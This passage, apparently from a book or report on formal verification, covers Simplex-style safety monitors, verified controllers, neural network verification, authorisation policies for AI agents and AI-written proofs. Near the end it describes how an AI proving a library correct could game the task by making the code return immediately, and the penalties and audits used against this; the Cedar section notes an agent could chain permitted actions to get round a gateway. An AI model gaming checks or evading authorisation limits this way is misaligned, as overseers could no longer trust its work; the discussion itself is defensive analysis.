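The standard design of this kind is Simplex, and its best-known account is a 2001 article by Lui Sha of the University of Illinois. A complex controller runs the system most of the time. A simple controller, which engineers have proved correct or know very well, stands by as a fallback. A monitor switches to the fallback before the system leaves the set of states from which the fallback can recover. Crenshaw (2008) describes the result as combining the safety of one algorithm with the features of the other.

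*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with two sorting programs, a fast one that nobody has managed to verify and a slow one with a proof. The fast program can rearrange the items but cannot add, delete or change any. One pass through its output then shows whether the items are in order. If they are not, or if a timer runs out first, the slow program sorts them instead. The final output is therefore correct even if the fast program is faulty.

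Control is harder to check because it is often impossible to tell whether a single steering command is right. The monitor therefore tests only whether the fallback could still recover after the command, so a clumsy or wasteful command can pass.

One of Sha's examples is an infusion pump that lets a patient press a button for more morphine after surgery. The patient is the unverifiable component, and the pump has to be safe however often the patient presses the button. Another is the Boeing 777, whose main flight-control software has a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747. The main software should keep the aircraft within conditions that the backup can handle. Confidence in that backup came from more than 25 years of use, so Simplex does not strictly require a proof, but a new fallback has no such record.

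The fallback must also run on time and be protected from faults in the complex controller. The University of Illinois's *Attack-Resilient Simplex (ARSimplex) Architecture for Autopilot System* describes a drone that keeps its essential software in a separate environment on the same processor and can fly home even after a cyberattack has disabled the normal flight controller.

### When must a car start braking?

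Suppose a neural network is driving a car straight towards a wall, and the fallback is to brake as hard as possible. The safety requirement is that the distance to the wall stays above zero. A monitor that tested this directly would intervene at the moment of impact. How much earlier it has to act depends on five quantities:

```
d   distance to the obstacle
v   current speed
b   deceleration that the brakes are certain to achieve
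A   greatest acceleration that the engine can produce
ε   longest time between two checks by the monitor
```

Braking to a stop takes v/b seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car covers v²/2b. That would be the whole answer if the monitor could react instantly. Since it may not run again for ε seconds, it has to allow for the worst that the network could do in the meantime, which is to accelerate at full power:

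```
distance covered before the next check     εv + Aε²/2
speed at the next check                    v + Aε
braking distance from that speed           (v + Aε)²/2b
```

The car needs room for both distances. Adding them and collecting terms gives the condition:

```
d  >  v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)
```

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with b = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and a check every tenth of a second, the first term is 40 metres and the second is 1.4 × 2.01, or about 2.8 metres. If the wall is more than about 42.8 metres away, the monitor allows any command from the network until the next check. Otherwise it brakes. With only one check per second, the required distance would rise to 69.4 metres.

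The proof uses the invariant d > v²/2b, which means the car can still stop in time. If the condition holds, even full acceleration preserves the invariant until the next check. If the condition fails, the car brakes, and d and v²/2b both shrink at v metres per second, so d stays larger until the car stops.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved this condition for robots that also drive in curves. They used KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems, in which a program makes decisions at certain moments and physical quantities change continuously in between. To keep the arithmetic manageable, they compared the required distance with the larger of the north–south and east–west gaps, so a robot may have to stay up to 41% further from an obstacle than necessary. The proof doesn't depend on how the controller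 chooses among the permitted actions, so it applies to a neural network as well as to a hand-written program.

The car needs more room when obstacles can move. In the example, it could take 4.14 seconds to stop, counting the wait for the next check. A pedestrian walking towards it at 2 metres per second covers 8.3 metres in that time, which raises the total distance needed to about 51 metres. The guarantee also becomes weaker, because nothing the car does can prevent someone from running into it. Mitsch and colleagues prove that the robot is stationary if a collision happens. They point out that it could still stop where others have no chance to avoid it, so a stricter version adds the distance they need to react and brake.

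A robot that never moves satisfies all of these safety conditions. Mitsch and colleagues therefore proved separately that their robot can reach a destination. They also proved that it can get across an intersection if the crossing vehicle does not stop there.

### Deriving the monitor from the proof

The braking condition is simple enough to code by hand, but mistakes are likely with more complicated models. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) describe how a theorem prover can derive the monitor from the verified model.

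The running example is a tank that must not overflow. It holds at most m litres and currently contains x litres. A controller sets the flow f between −1 and 1 litre per second, where negative values drain the tank, and acts at least once every ε seconds. The flow is safe if f is at most (m − x)/ε, because the tank then cannot fill up before the controller acts again.

While the system runs, the monitor has to determine whether the model permits a change from the previous measured state to the present one. The model contains free choices and a differential equation, which make the question too slow to settle directly. The prover therefore simplifies it in advance. It replaces the equation with its solution and eliminates the choices, proving each time that the simpler formula implies the original one. Only arithmetic remains:

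```
-1 <= f   and   f <= (m - x_old)/ε          the controller chose a permitted flow
x_new = x_old + f*t                         the level changed as predicted
x_old >= 0   and   x_new >= 0               the level was never negative
0 <= t   and   t <= ε                       the controller acted on time
```

If these conditions hold, the safety proof covers what has just happened. Mitsch and Platzer mention that someone writing the conditions by hand could easily make the mistake of requiring t = 0, because the model sets the clock t to zero at the start of each cycle. The clock is already running by the time the monitor reads it.

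ModelPlex can produce three monitors from one model. A controller monitor checks each command before it takes effect, and a model monitor checks afterwards whether the physical system responded as predicted. A prediction monitor leaves a margin for disturbances up to a stated size, but no margin is large enough if the real system can differ from the model without limit. In a simulation of a one-litre tank with a command every two seconds, the controller monitor rejected an excessive inflow after four seconds. Later the level began to rise slightly faster than the command should have caused, which a monitor that checked only commands would have missed. The model monitor detected this at 14 seconds, early enough for the fallback to keep the tank from overflowing.

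The monitors are small compared with the proofs behind them. For an earlier version of the robot, the safety proof had 3,350 steps, while the controller monitor had 108 arithmetic, comparison and logical operations. Deriving the monitor took 23 seconds on a laptop.

This formula uses exact real numbers but a processor rounds, which leaves a gap between the formula and a running program. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes a tool called VeriPhy that closes this gap by turning the monitors into machine code through a chain of proofs in several theorem provers. Platzer also describes using such monitors as a sandbox for reinforcement learning, so that a controller learning by trial and error can try only actions that pass the monitor.

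### A theorem prover aboard a drone

Another approach is to run a theorem prover during the flight. In *Verification framework for control theory of aircraft*, Jasim and Veres (2022) propose running MetiTarski, an automatic prover for inequalities between real numbers, on the drone itself. Denman, Zaki and colleagues (2011) had already used MetiTarski at the design stage to analyse the stability of a Learjet's autopilot, in *Towards Flight Control Verification Using Automated Theorem Proving*.

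Jasim and Veres first used Isabelle to prove the drone's control method stable under stated limits on disturbances. The proof uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity that behaves somewhat like energy. If it keeps falling whenever the drone deviates from its intended motion, the deviation dies away. During flight, the autopilot would send its current measurements to MetiTarski, which would try to prove that the quantity is falling. A failed proof could mean that the drone has left its safe operating range, so the autopilot would warn the pilot or begin an emergency landing. They tested this in simulation, with a sustained gust too strong for the controller.

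This gives less protection than Simplex. The warning may come only after the drone has become unstable, and nobody has proved that the emergency landing will succeed from that state. It is also unclear what a prover adds in flight. Once the autopilot has filled in the current values, the remaining work is close to a calculation, and ModelPlex does the difficult reasoning on the ground.

### Unsafe advice from ACAS X

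Airliners carry a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. ACAS X is a newer system of this kind, developed for the US Federal Aviation Administration. It takes its advice from an enormous table that a computer optimised using a probabilistic model of encounters, so there is no short rule to prove correct.

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues, including Platzer, instead used KeYmaera to prove which advice is safe in which situations, in work published in 2015 and extended in 2017. The two aircraft must never be within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. If both are flying level at the same height and one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, that pilot is usually assumed to react after five seconds and pull up at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity. The aircraft reaches the required rate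 of climb 3.1 seconds later, having gained 39 feet, and needs another 2.4 seconds to gain the rest of the 100 feet. The advice is therefore safe only if it comes at least 10.6 seconds before the horizontal distance falls to 500 feet. The theorem also covers other positions, speeds and kinds of advice.

The team compared these results with the actual table and found situations in which ACAS X gave advice that the theorem did not support. Some of this advice might still have been safe, because the system can correct it a few seconds later. The 2017 version of the proof therefore accounts for later advice.

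Platzer lists ACAS X among the systems that KeYmaera X, the current version of the prover, helped to verify. More exactly, the team verified the conditions for safe advice, then used them to look for faults in the table. These conditions assume that pilots follow the advice and that the other aircraft keeps flying straight.

### Proving the neural network itself

A monitor would be less necessary if engineers could prove the controller safe directly. ACAS Xu, the version for uncrewed aircraft, became the standard test of this. It recommends turns, and its table took up more than two gigabytes. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table in under three megabytes. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a solver that could prove properties of these networks. (The name refers to the simplex algorithm for linear inequalities, which has nothing to do with Sha's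 design.)

Each of the networks has 300 units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Two of them are enough to build a dose limiter with a maximum of 10:

```
dose = relu(x) - relu(x - 10)
```

To prove that the dose never exceeds 10, a solver can consider each ReLU switched on or off:

```
first off, second off     dose = 0
first on,  second off     dose = x, and x is at most 10
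first on,  second on      dose = x - (x - 10) = 10
first off, second on      impossible, since x cannot be both below 0 and above 10
```

Within each case, the network is a linear formula, which is easy to analyse. Two ReLUs give four cases, but 300 give far too many to check one by one. Reluplex saves work by splitting into cases only when necessary.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the general problem is NP-complete. Given an input that causes a violation, anyone can quickly confirm the violation by running the network on it. But unless P equals NP, no method can always find such an input, or rule one out, in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Methods can still usually work well, as SMT solvers do.

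Reluplex proved, among other properties, that a network would not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. It also found a counterexample to another property in one of the networks. Some of the proofs took many hours, but later tools do most of them in seconds.

Since 2020 these tools have competed in an annual contest called VNN-COMP. By 2023 its problems ranged from the ACAS Xu networks to VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The advance is smaller than VGG-16's size suggests, because difficulty also depends on the property being checked. A typical property for an image classifier is that small changes to certain pixels of one picture do not alter the label. If only a few pixels can change slightly, most of the ReLUs cannot switch, and the tool has few cases to check. The ACAS Xu properties cover large ranges of positions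 and speeds, which can make a much smaller network harder to analyse.

In 2024, Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried a different approach on very small transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They trained the networks to pick the largest of a few numbers. With four numbers between 0 and 63, there are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running the network on all of them proves exactly how accurate it is. The team looked for shorter proofs by first working out how the network found its answer. They tried 102 proof strategies on networks from 151 training runs, and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network and tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. A network's weights contain many small irregularities that follow no pattern, and a short proof has to use a worst-case estimate for each one. These estimates add up quickly,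 which is a serious obstacle for larger models.

Proofs about networks also leave out what happens after the output. The ACAS Xu property concerns one piece of advice in one situation, but avoiding a collision depends on a series of advisories and on how the aircraft move between them. The braking proof covers the motion, not the network, so it remains valid if someone retrains the network, whereas a proof about the weights must be redone.

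### Authorising the actions of AI agents

For an AI agent that works through software, the equivalent of the braking monitor is a program that permits or refuses each request. Cedar, an open-source language from Amazon for writing such rules, is one candidate. If a hospital let an agent adjust infusion pumps, its policy could include:

```
permit (principal == Agent::"ward-assistant",
        action == Action::"setDose",
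        resource)
when { context.dose <= resource.maximum };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"setDose", resource)
when { resource.locked };
```

Cedar refuses any request that no rule permits, and a single matching "forbid" rule overrides every "permit" rule. Its developers proved both facts in Lean. The language has no loops, so it always reaches a decision.

The proofs are about a model of Cedar written in Lean. Customers run a separate program written in Rust, and the developers compare the two by sending many random requests to both. In 2024 they reported that the proofs had exposed four bugs in the part that checks policies for errors, and that random testing had found 21 more in various parts of Cedar. By the strict definition, only the model is verified, though the Rust program is well tested against it.

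Amazon's AgentCore, a service for running AI agents, can apply Cedar policies to an agent's requests to use outside tools. The policies are enforced at a gateway outside the agent's own code, so a malicious document that causes the agent to request a dangerous dose cannot make the gateway allow it.

Cedar evaluates each request separately. If another rule lets the same agent change a pump's maximum, the agent can raise the maximum and then request a dose that the policy above now permits. To prevent this, the policy's author has to notice the combination, or the system has to keep a record of past actions and include it in each request.

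### What a monitor depends on

The braking monitor needs the correct distance to the wall. If the sensor can be wrong by up to a metre, the monitor can require an extra metre. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to systems whose true state the sensors cannot fully reveal. These methods rely on a known limit to the error, which does not cover a camera system that fails to recognise a pedestrian. The camera system then reports no pedestrian, and the monitor lets the car continue. If the camera system is a neural network, the car's safety again depends on an unproved component.

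Measurements can also arrive late. At 20 metres per second, a reading that is half a second old overstates the distance to the wall by ten metres. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, develops monitors for learned controllers that account for such delays, and has tested them in a driving simulator. A backup controller that is certain to bring the system back on course eventually may still be too slow. According to Adhikary and Dey (2026), in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems with Simplex*, existing methods for designing backup controllers do not set a real-time deadline for this recovery.

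The fallback must also be able to reach a safe state. A car can usually stop safely, though not on a railway crossing. An aircraft's fallback has to fly it to a landing, which makes the fallback harder to prove correct. A fallback that once worked can also fail after the system is damaged. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a system responds to commands, so that the original Simplex design no longer works.

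Refusing an AI agent's request usually leaves everything as it was. This is safe if the request was to delete a database, but perhaps not if it was to restart a failed cooling system. There is often more time to review an agent's action than a car's, since a bank can hold a large transfer for a day while someone checks it. Sensing is harder, because a gateway can read the amount of a transfer or the name of a file, but no instrument measures whether an email is deceptive or whether advice will harm the person who follows it. An agent allowed to send email can therefore do damage with messages that satisfy every rule its gateway can check.

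## Verified software in service

Engineers have relied on proofs for decades in trains, aircraft and processors, where failures have serious consequences and the rules can be stated exactly.

### The driverless Métro line

In the late 1980s RATP, the company that runs the Paris Métro, introduced its first software-based train control system, SACEM. After testing was officially complete, trials on the track showed unsafe behaviour. Experts then tried to prove the software correct by hand and found safety bugs that the tests had missed. Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, reports that nobody had detected unsafe behaviour in 26 years of operation.

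One of those experts was Jean-Raymond Abrial, the inventor of the B method. RATP paid for tools to support the method and required its supplier to use it for the software that protects trains on the driverless line 14, which opened in October 1998. A programmer using B begins with a short abstract description, which might state only that two trains never occupy the same stretch of track. The next version adds detail, such as how the system learns where each train is, and comes with proof obligations to show that it still satisfies the first. After several steps, the description is detailed enough for a tool to translate it into ordinary code.

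The line 14 software consisted of 110,000 lines of B, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2023) reports that nobody detected a bug in testing or in service after the team finished the proofs, and that the software was still at version 1.0 in 2007. Bonvoisin wrote in 2016 that it had never needed modification. CLEARSY's *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024) reports that software developed with B still controls the line after its recent extension, though CLEARSY sells the B tools and so has an interest in B's success.

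This record is not enough by itself to show that the software meets the strictest safety targets. Even if a hundred trains had run day and night from 1998 to 2016, they would have logged only about 16 million hours. By the 3/λ rule, that many hours without a failure would support the claim that the failure rate is below about one in five million hours, a bound 200 times the target for airliners.

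RATP's later experience is better evidence that proof makes a difference. European procurement rules prevented RATP from demanding B from every supplier, so some delivered software developed and tested conventionally. From 2010, RATP's own engineers translated such software for lines 5 and 13 into a formal model and tried to prove that it met its safety requirements. Bonvoisin writes that each use of this approach revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed, in time to fix them before the software entered service. Bonvoisin does not say how many bugs there were or how dangerous they were, but does report that replacing validation tests with proof cut the total validation work by about a quarter. The first proof takes as much work as conventional validation, and the savings come when the software changes.

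This is also close to meta-control, since the buyer did not have to trust any of the supplier's claims. Unlike in proof-carrying code, however, the buyer had to construct the proof.

### Railway interlockings

An interlocking controls the signals and points in one area and blocks any combination of settings that could make trains collide. According to Bonvoisin (2017), in *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP*, no supplier used the B method to develop a computerised interlocking, and its language was too different from what signalling engineers knew. Thales instead developed its interlockings for lines 1, 4, 8 and 12 in the usual way and then applied Prover Certifier, a tool that combines model checking with proof by induction.

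Interlockings suit automatic provers because their logic consists largely of true-or-false variables. The largest train control system in Kanso and Setzer's *A Light-Weight Integration of Automated and Interactive Theorem Proving* (2016) has about 600 of these variables, a number that SAT solvers can often handle.

Choosing what to prove is the harder problem. Engineers check an interlocking against signalling principles, such as the rule that points must be locked in position before a signal lets a train cross them. Railway experts normally judge whether these principles are enough to prevent accidents. Kanso and Setzer used the proof assistant Agda to prove that, in an abstract model of a railway, their principles do rule out collisions and derailments. An automatic prover then only had to show that a particular control system obeyed the principles. Experts still have to confirm that the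 model defines a collision correctly, but this is easier than judging every principle. Kanso and Setzer applied the method to a real control system as research, and their work is not evidence about performance in service.

### Intel after the Pentium error

In 1994 users discovered that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided incorrectly. It gave about 1.33374 for 4,195,835 divided by 3,145,727, when the correct answer is about 1.33382. The chip computed quotients using a lookup table, and five of the table's entries were wrongly zero. Intel estimated that the error would affect one in nine billion random divisions, so ordinary testing had little chance of finding it. Replacing the chips cost the company $475 million.

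Division is a good candidate for proof because its specification is short. The result must be the exact quotient, rounded to a number the processor can store. Intel expanded its use of formal verification after the error. It hired John Harrison, who had developed the proof assistant HOL Light, and he used it to verify methods for calculating quotients, square roots and functions such as sine.

Proof at first supplemented testing, but for the Core i7 processor Intel made it the main way of checking the execution cluster, the part of each core that carries out instructions. Roope Kaivola and colleagues at Intel reported in 2009 that they had entirely dropped the usual testing method for this component, in which engineers simulate the design until the tests have covered enough of its behaviour. They relied mainly on symbolic simulation, which runs a circuit on symbols that stand for any input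 instead of on particular numbers. The work took about twenty person-years. Intel can spread that cost over millions of chips, and it cannot easily repair a circuit after selling it.

### Airbus and the rules for aircraft software

Makers of airliners also have to convince a regulator that their software is safe. The usual guidance for aircraft software is DO-178C, which lists what a developer must demonstrate, mostly by reviews and tests. A supplement called DO-333, published in 2011, explains when formal analysis can replace some of those reviews and tests.

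Airbus had started replacing some unit tests with proofs before the DO-333 supplement existed. For some of the software on the A380, its engineers wrote preconditions and postconditions for individual C functions and proved them with a tool instead of unit testing each function. They still tested the complete software on its real hardware. DO-333 requires a developer to justify that the analysis method is sound, so a tool that sometimes misses errors cannot replace these tests.

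In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues report compiler bugs they found and point out that a faulty compiler could undermine Airbus's verification of its flight-control software.

### CompCert and the random programs

Yang and colleagues had built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. Generating such programs is difficult because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined, and a program that triggers any of them has no correct result. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If one compiler's version produced a different output from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

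Voting among compilers can fail if several make the same mistake, as the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment did. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suggest this is because most compiler bugs are in code that works on an internal form of the program, and these forms differ greatly between compilers.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes more than 325 bugs reported to the developers of 11 compilers over three years. Every compiler, including some that engineers routinely use for safety-critical devices, crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. A common precaution is to turn off optimisation, the stage that makes programs faster, but 4 of the bugs in GCC and 19 of those in LLVM appeared even then.

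One of the 11 was CompCert, which Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France had developed together with a proof in Rocq. The theorem is that if CompCert successfully compiles a C program, and the program never does anything undefined, the resulting assembly code behaves as the C program should. Csmith found errors here too. The first involved this function:

```
int bar (unsigned x) {
    return -1 <= (1 && x);
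}
```

The expression in brackets is always 0 or 1, so the comparison is true and the function should return 1, but the code CompCert generated returned 0. This bug and five similar ones were in the unproved front end, which translates the source text into a simpler form before the verified stages begin. Two more bugs came from a gap in the formal model of the processor, but the next tool in the chain rejected the faulty code.

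Leroy responded by extending the proof to some of the front end. By early 2011, the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith had found no wrong-code errors, after about six years of processor time. The test did not cover floating-point arithmetic or recursion, which Csmith's programs did not contain at the time. After CompCert passed a later round of testing, Regehr argued in *Trust, But Verify* that an independent test is reassuring even when there is a proof.

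*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* puts the effort for the CompCert compiler's proof at six person-years and reports that little of the software industry uses the result. CompCert is used in a few safety-critical applications, including the control of emergency generators at nuclear power plants, but it is not listed as an option in one of the most popular surveys of programmers. Programs compiled with CompCert can be slower because other compilers use aggressive, unverified optimisations.

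### The seL4 microkernel

seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system kernel that keeps only the functions that cannot run anywhere else, such as separating the memory of different programs. Device drivers, networking and file storage run outside it as ordinary programs. If one of them fails, the kernel can keep the damage from spreading.

Klein (2009) reported what was, to the team's knowledge, the first proof that a complete general-purpose kernel always follows its specification. The kernel, seL4, had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. The proof left out the assembly code and the code that starts the machine, and covered 7,500 lines of the C, according to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that created seL4. It took 200,000 lines of Isabelle. The developers finished it on 29 July 2009, when they replaced the last `sorry`, Isabelle's placeholder for a missing proof.

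Estimates of the effort to verify the seL4 kernel vary because they cover different work. In *seL4*, Heiser (2026) gives 11 person-years for the proof alone. The figure of 20 cited elsewhere includes general tools the team had to build first, and Trustworthy Systems counts about 25 for the whole project, including the kernel's design and code. The team estimated that a second kernel of this kind would take 8 person-years.

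Later proofs added security properties, such as that a program cannot read or change another program's data without permission. The team also applied translation validation to the compiled kernel, so on some processors the guarantee covers the machine code without requiring trust in the compiler.

seL4 was soon protecting vehicles. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, engineers from several companies and universities installed it on autonomous air and ground vehicles, including a Boeing helicopter called the Little Bird. Professional hackers started with full control of one part of the helicopter's computer, a virtual machine running Linux, and could not break out of it to reach the rest. Heiser adds that in 2021 DARPA invited hackers at the DEF CON conference to steal a drone running seL4, and nobody succeeded. Failed attacks over a short period are weak evidence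 about rare errors. They do show that the arrangement works against skilled people who are trying to defeat it, which hours of normal service would not.

The Chinese manufacturer NIO has used the seL4 kernel in its electric cars since 2024. Adoption has otherwise been slow, partly because the kernel provides so little. Heiser, who helped create it, calls it "the assembly language of OSes" and acknowledges that most successful users worked closely with its creators or hired several graduates from their university.

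The seL4 proofs are still growing and now exceed a million lines. In June 2026 Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the original verification, finished proving the correctness of a version for systems that run critical and less critical tasks on the same processor. The proof covers RISC-V processors, and one for 64-bit Arm is under way. In August the company finished proving that seL4 keeps data confidential on 64-bit Arm. Nobody has yet verified a version that uses several processor cores, although work on one has begun.

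### Would these programs have been reliable anyway?

The seL4 project reports that in more than 15 years nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code, which now has about 10,000 lines. Heiser quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines for ordinary software, which would mean at least ten in code of this size. If bugs occur independently and ten is the average, the chance of none is e⁻¹⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

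But people who write a kernel with a proof in mind are more careful than ordinary programmers. If their care alone had cut the bug rate to a tenth of the usual one, we would expect one bug, and the chance of having none would be 37%. A clean record of this size therefore isn't enough to separate the effect of the proof from that of unusually good engineering.

The successful projects also shared advantages that would probably have given their software fewer bugs than average under any method. Each had an owner who could pay for years of work and for whom failure would have been very expensive. The requirements were clear and changed slowly. The rules for division have hardly changed in decades, and line 14 went at least 18 years without a software update. Most of the programs are small, although engineers can verify a larger one if they design it for proof from the start, as they did with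 line 14's 86,000 lines of code. Projects that gave up on a proof are also less likely to publish an account of it, and several of the records here come from people who did the work or sell the tools.

Comparing the verified and unverified parts of one system removes some of these differences, because the same people usually wrote both to similar standards. CompCert gives the clearest result. Of the 79 bugs that Yang and colleagues reported in GCC, 49 were in the middle end, where most optimisation takes place, and none were in the front end. CompCert had six bugs in its unverified front end and none in its verified middle end. Proof seems to have removed errors from the part of a compiler where they are usually most common. The numbers are small, and CompCert performs fewer optimisations than GCC, but it is hard to explain the reversal by careful programming alone.

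In seL4 the same comparison favours proof, but less decisively. The developers have found defects in mature unverified versions and in each kind of unproved code that the verified versions rely on. The July 2026 release notes (seL4, 2026) list a flaw in an unverified version that let an attacker run any code with the kernel's full privileges, and a crash in verified versions caused by an operation that was assumed to be safe in the proof. However, the unproved parts include code for running on several cores and for controlling hardware directly, which is hard to write as well as to verify, so they might have had more bugs than the proved parts even without any proofs.

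The version for tasks of mixed criticality avoids part of this problem, because it is the same code before and after the proof. It had been in use for years when Proofcraft began to verify it, and according to the release notes, the proof work uncovered a number of the problems fixed in July. RATP's proofs of its suppliers' software also uncovered bugs in programs that had already passed their tests.

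A later release, seL4 17.0.0, fixed further problems in unverified versions and in code the proofs do not cover, several of which Anthropic had reported. seL4's announcement lists no errors in the proved code, but it does not indicate whether Anthropic searched that code as thoroughly, so the absence of reported errors is only mild support for the proofs.

This evidence suggests that proof removes errors that careful engineers and extensive tests miss, at least in software of this kind. It is much less informative about large programs that change every week. The little data available for seL4 suggests that proof effort grows with the square of a program's size. If that holds for Linux, which has about 40 million lines, 4,000 times as many as seL4, verifying it would take 16 million times the effort. Based on the estimate of 8 person-years for a second seL4, that is 128 million person-years.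 Heiser notes that dividing a program into separate modules can reduce the total. The calculation also assumes that people write most of the proof by hand, which is no longer true of every project.

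## Proofs written by AI systems

Proof-carrying code requires a program's supplier to find the proof, which was too much work for most suppliers. AI systems can now do much of that work. They make many mistakes, but a proof checker tests a proof the same way whoever wrote it, so most of those mistakes only waste computing time.

### Proof by trial and error

Suppose an AI agent, which is a language model equipped with software tools, has to prove the dose limiter correct in a proof assistant. It splits the proof into the usual two cases and tries to settle both from the precondition alone. The proof assistant accepts the case in which the routine returns the maximum. For the other case it returns an error that lists the available facts and the statement still to be proved:

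```
known            0 <= requested
                 0 <= maximum
                 not (requested > maximum)
still to prove   requested <= maximum
```

The agent had overlooked the third fact. It adds that fact and resubmits the proof, and the kernel accepts it. Long proofs go through this loop many times. The errors are helpful because they identify the step that failed, whereas a failed test often shows only that something is wrong.

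A sound checker also makes it safe for an agent to keep trying, because it will never accept a proof of a false statement, however many attempts the agent makes. If each attempt at proving a true statement has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifty attempts is 92%. With tests, repeated attempts also make it more likely that a wrong program will be accepted. If a set of tests passes one wrong program in a hundred, an agent that submits fifty unrelated wrong programs has about a 40% chance of getting at least one through. A kernel with a soundness error can likewise accept a proof of a false statement, so such errors matter more when the author can make thousands of attempts.

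*Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested how much this loop helps. The tasks came from a benchmark for "vericoding", in which a model receives a formal specification and has to write both the program and its proof. Under the benchmark's original method, newer models from American companies did about as well as earlier ones had when they answered without extended reasoning. Results improved greatly when Yao let the models work as agents that could also search Lean's mathematics library. With up to 50 calls to the model per task, GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of 423 tasks in Lean. The search tool probably accounts for some of the gain, but success also rose with the number of calls.

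Yao then tried dividing the work among several agents that explored different approaches. One such design solved more of the moderately difficult tasks and used less computation. On the hardest tasks, a single agent that worked without interruption did better.

Large proofs are too long for one agent. In an earlier trial, described in Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It*, Claude Code could complete many complex steps but needed an expert as its "project manager". When Claude later proved Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, software did most of the project management. Anthropic reports that the first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded with a shared map of theorem statements, which showed how the theorems depended on each other and helped the agents choose what to prove next. Dozens of agents finished in 11 days,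 with only occasional instructions from a researcher, such as which theorem to prioritise. They wrote about six billion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models produce.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Mathematicians had already stated Fermat's Last Theorem precisely, but most software has no formal specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and the company Theorem published OSS-Verify, a project that addresses this by using tests programmers have already written. According to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the motive is that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in ordinary software, so the usual defences are no longer sufficient.

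The tests are fuzz tests, which pass generated data to a library to see whether anything breaks. For a compression library, one might look like this:

```
fuzz_test(data):
    packed   := compress(data)
    unpacked := decompress(packed)
    assert unpacked = data
```

A fuzzer runs a test on millions of inputs and reports any crash or failed assertion. Google's OSS-Fuzz service does this for many open-source projects. OSS-Verify instead requires a proof that the same test passes on every input smaller than 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits.

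Lim, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-QED*, describe the procedure in detail before criticising it. A compiler first combines the library and the test into one program for RISC-V processors. For C and C++ code, it adds checks that turn invalid memory accesses and undefined behaviour into crashes. Without these, a program could read past the end of an array and carry on as if nothing had happened. Another tool then combines the machine code with formal models of the processor and of a Linux process, and generates the theorem. In outline:

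```
for every input smaller than 64 MB,
for every memory layout that the model allows,
and for every response that the modelled operating system may give:
    the program finishes normally
```

Nobody writes any part of this theorem's statement by hand for an individual library. Claude writes a proof, and Rocq's kernel checks it. The theorem is about machine code, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

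*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (Smith, 2026) describes a project that covered 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. Reading all 180 million lines at one line per second would take more than five and a half years nonstop. A Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), mentions about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. That proof is three times as long as the original seL4 proof, which took 11 person-years. Line counts are a poor measure of difficulty, since an AI system has little reason to be brief, but writing this much by hand would not have been feasible.

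The proof attempts also exposed hundreds of bugs in libraries that already had fuzz tests. According to OpenNET, one was a buffer overflow in libexpat, which many programs use to read XML files. Lim and colleagues mention bugs that appear only with inputs of tens of megabytes, which fuzzing is unlikely to reach. A proof has to cover all inputs, so an agent that cannot complete one has a reason to check the very large ones.

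### When the author can also change the program

If the library has a bug, the theorem is false, and someone has to fix the bug before a proof is possible. In OSS-Verify, Claude wrote the fix, the tool generated a new theorem for the altered program, and Claude proved the new theorem.

This lets the author control more than the proof. The easiest way to stop a decompressor from crashing is to make it return immediately on every input, just as the easiest way to prevent overdoses is to make the limiter always return zero. If the test checks only for crashes, the kernel will accept the proof. This is an example of reward hacking, in which an AI system earns a high score by meeting the literal terms of a task while defeating its purpose.

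To guard against cheating, the project deducted credit from Claude for each change to a library and gave it credit for proving which inputs the change affected. The team also logged and audited all the changes. The proofs are probably the most useful guard, because a proof that a change affects only inputs that used to cause a crash leaves little room for cheating. The penalty only makes cheating less rewarding, and the audit depends on someone noticing the cheating.

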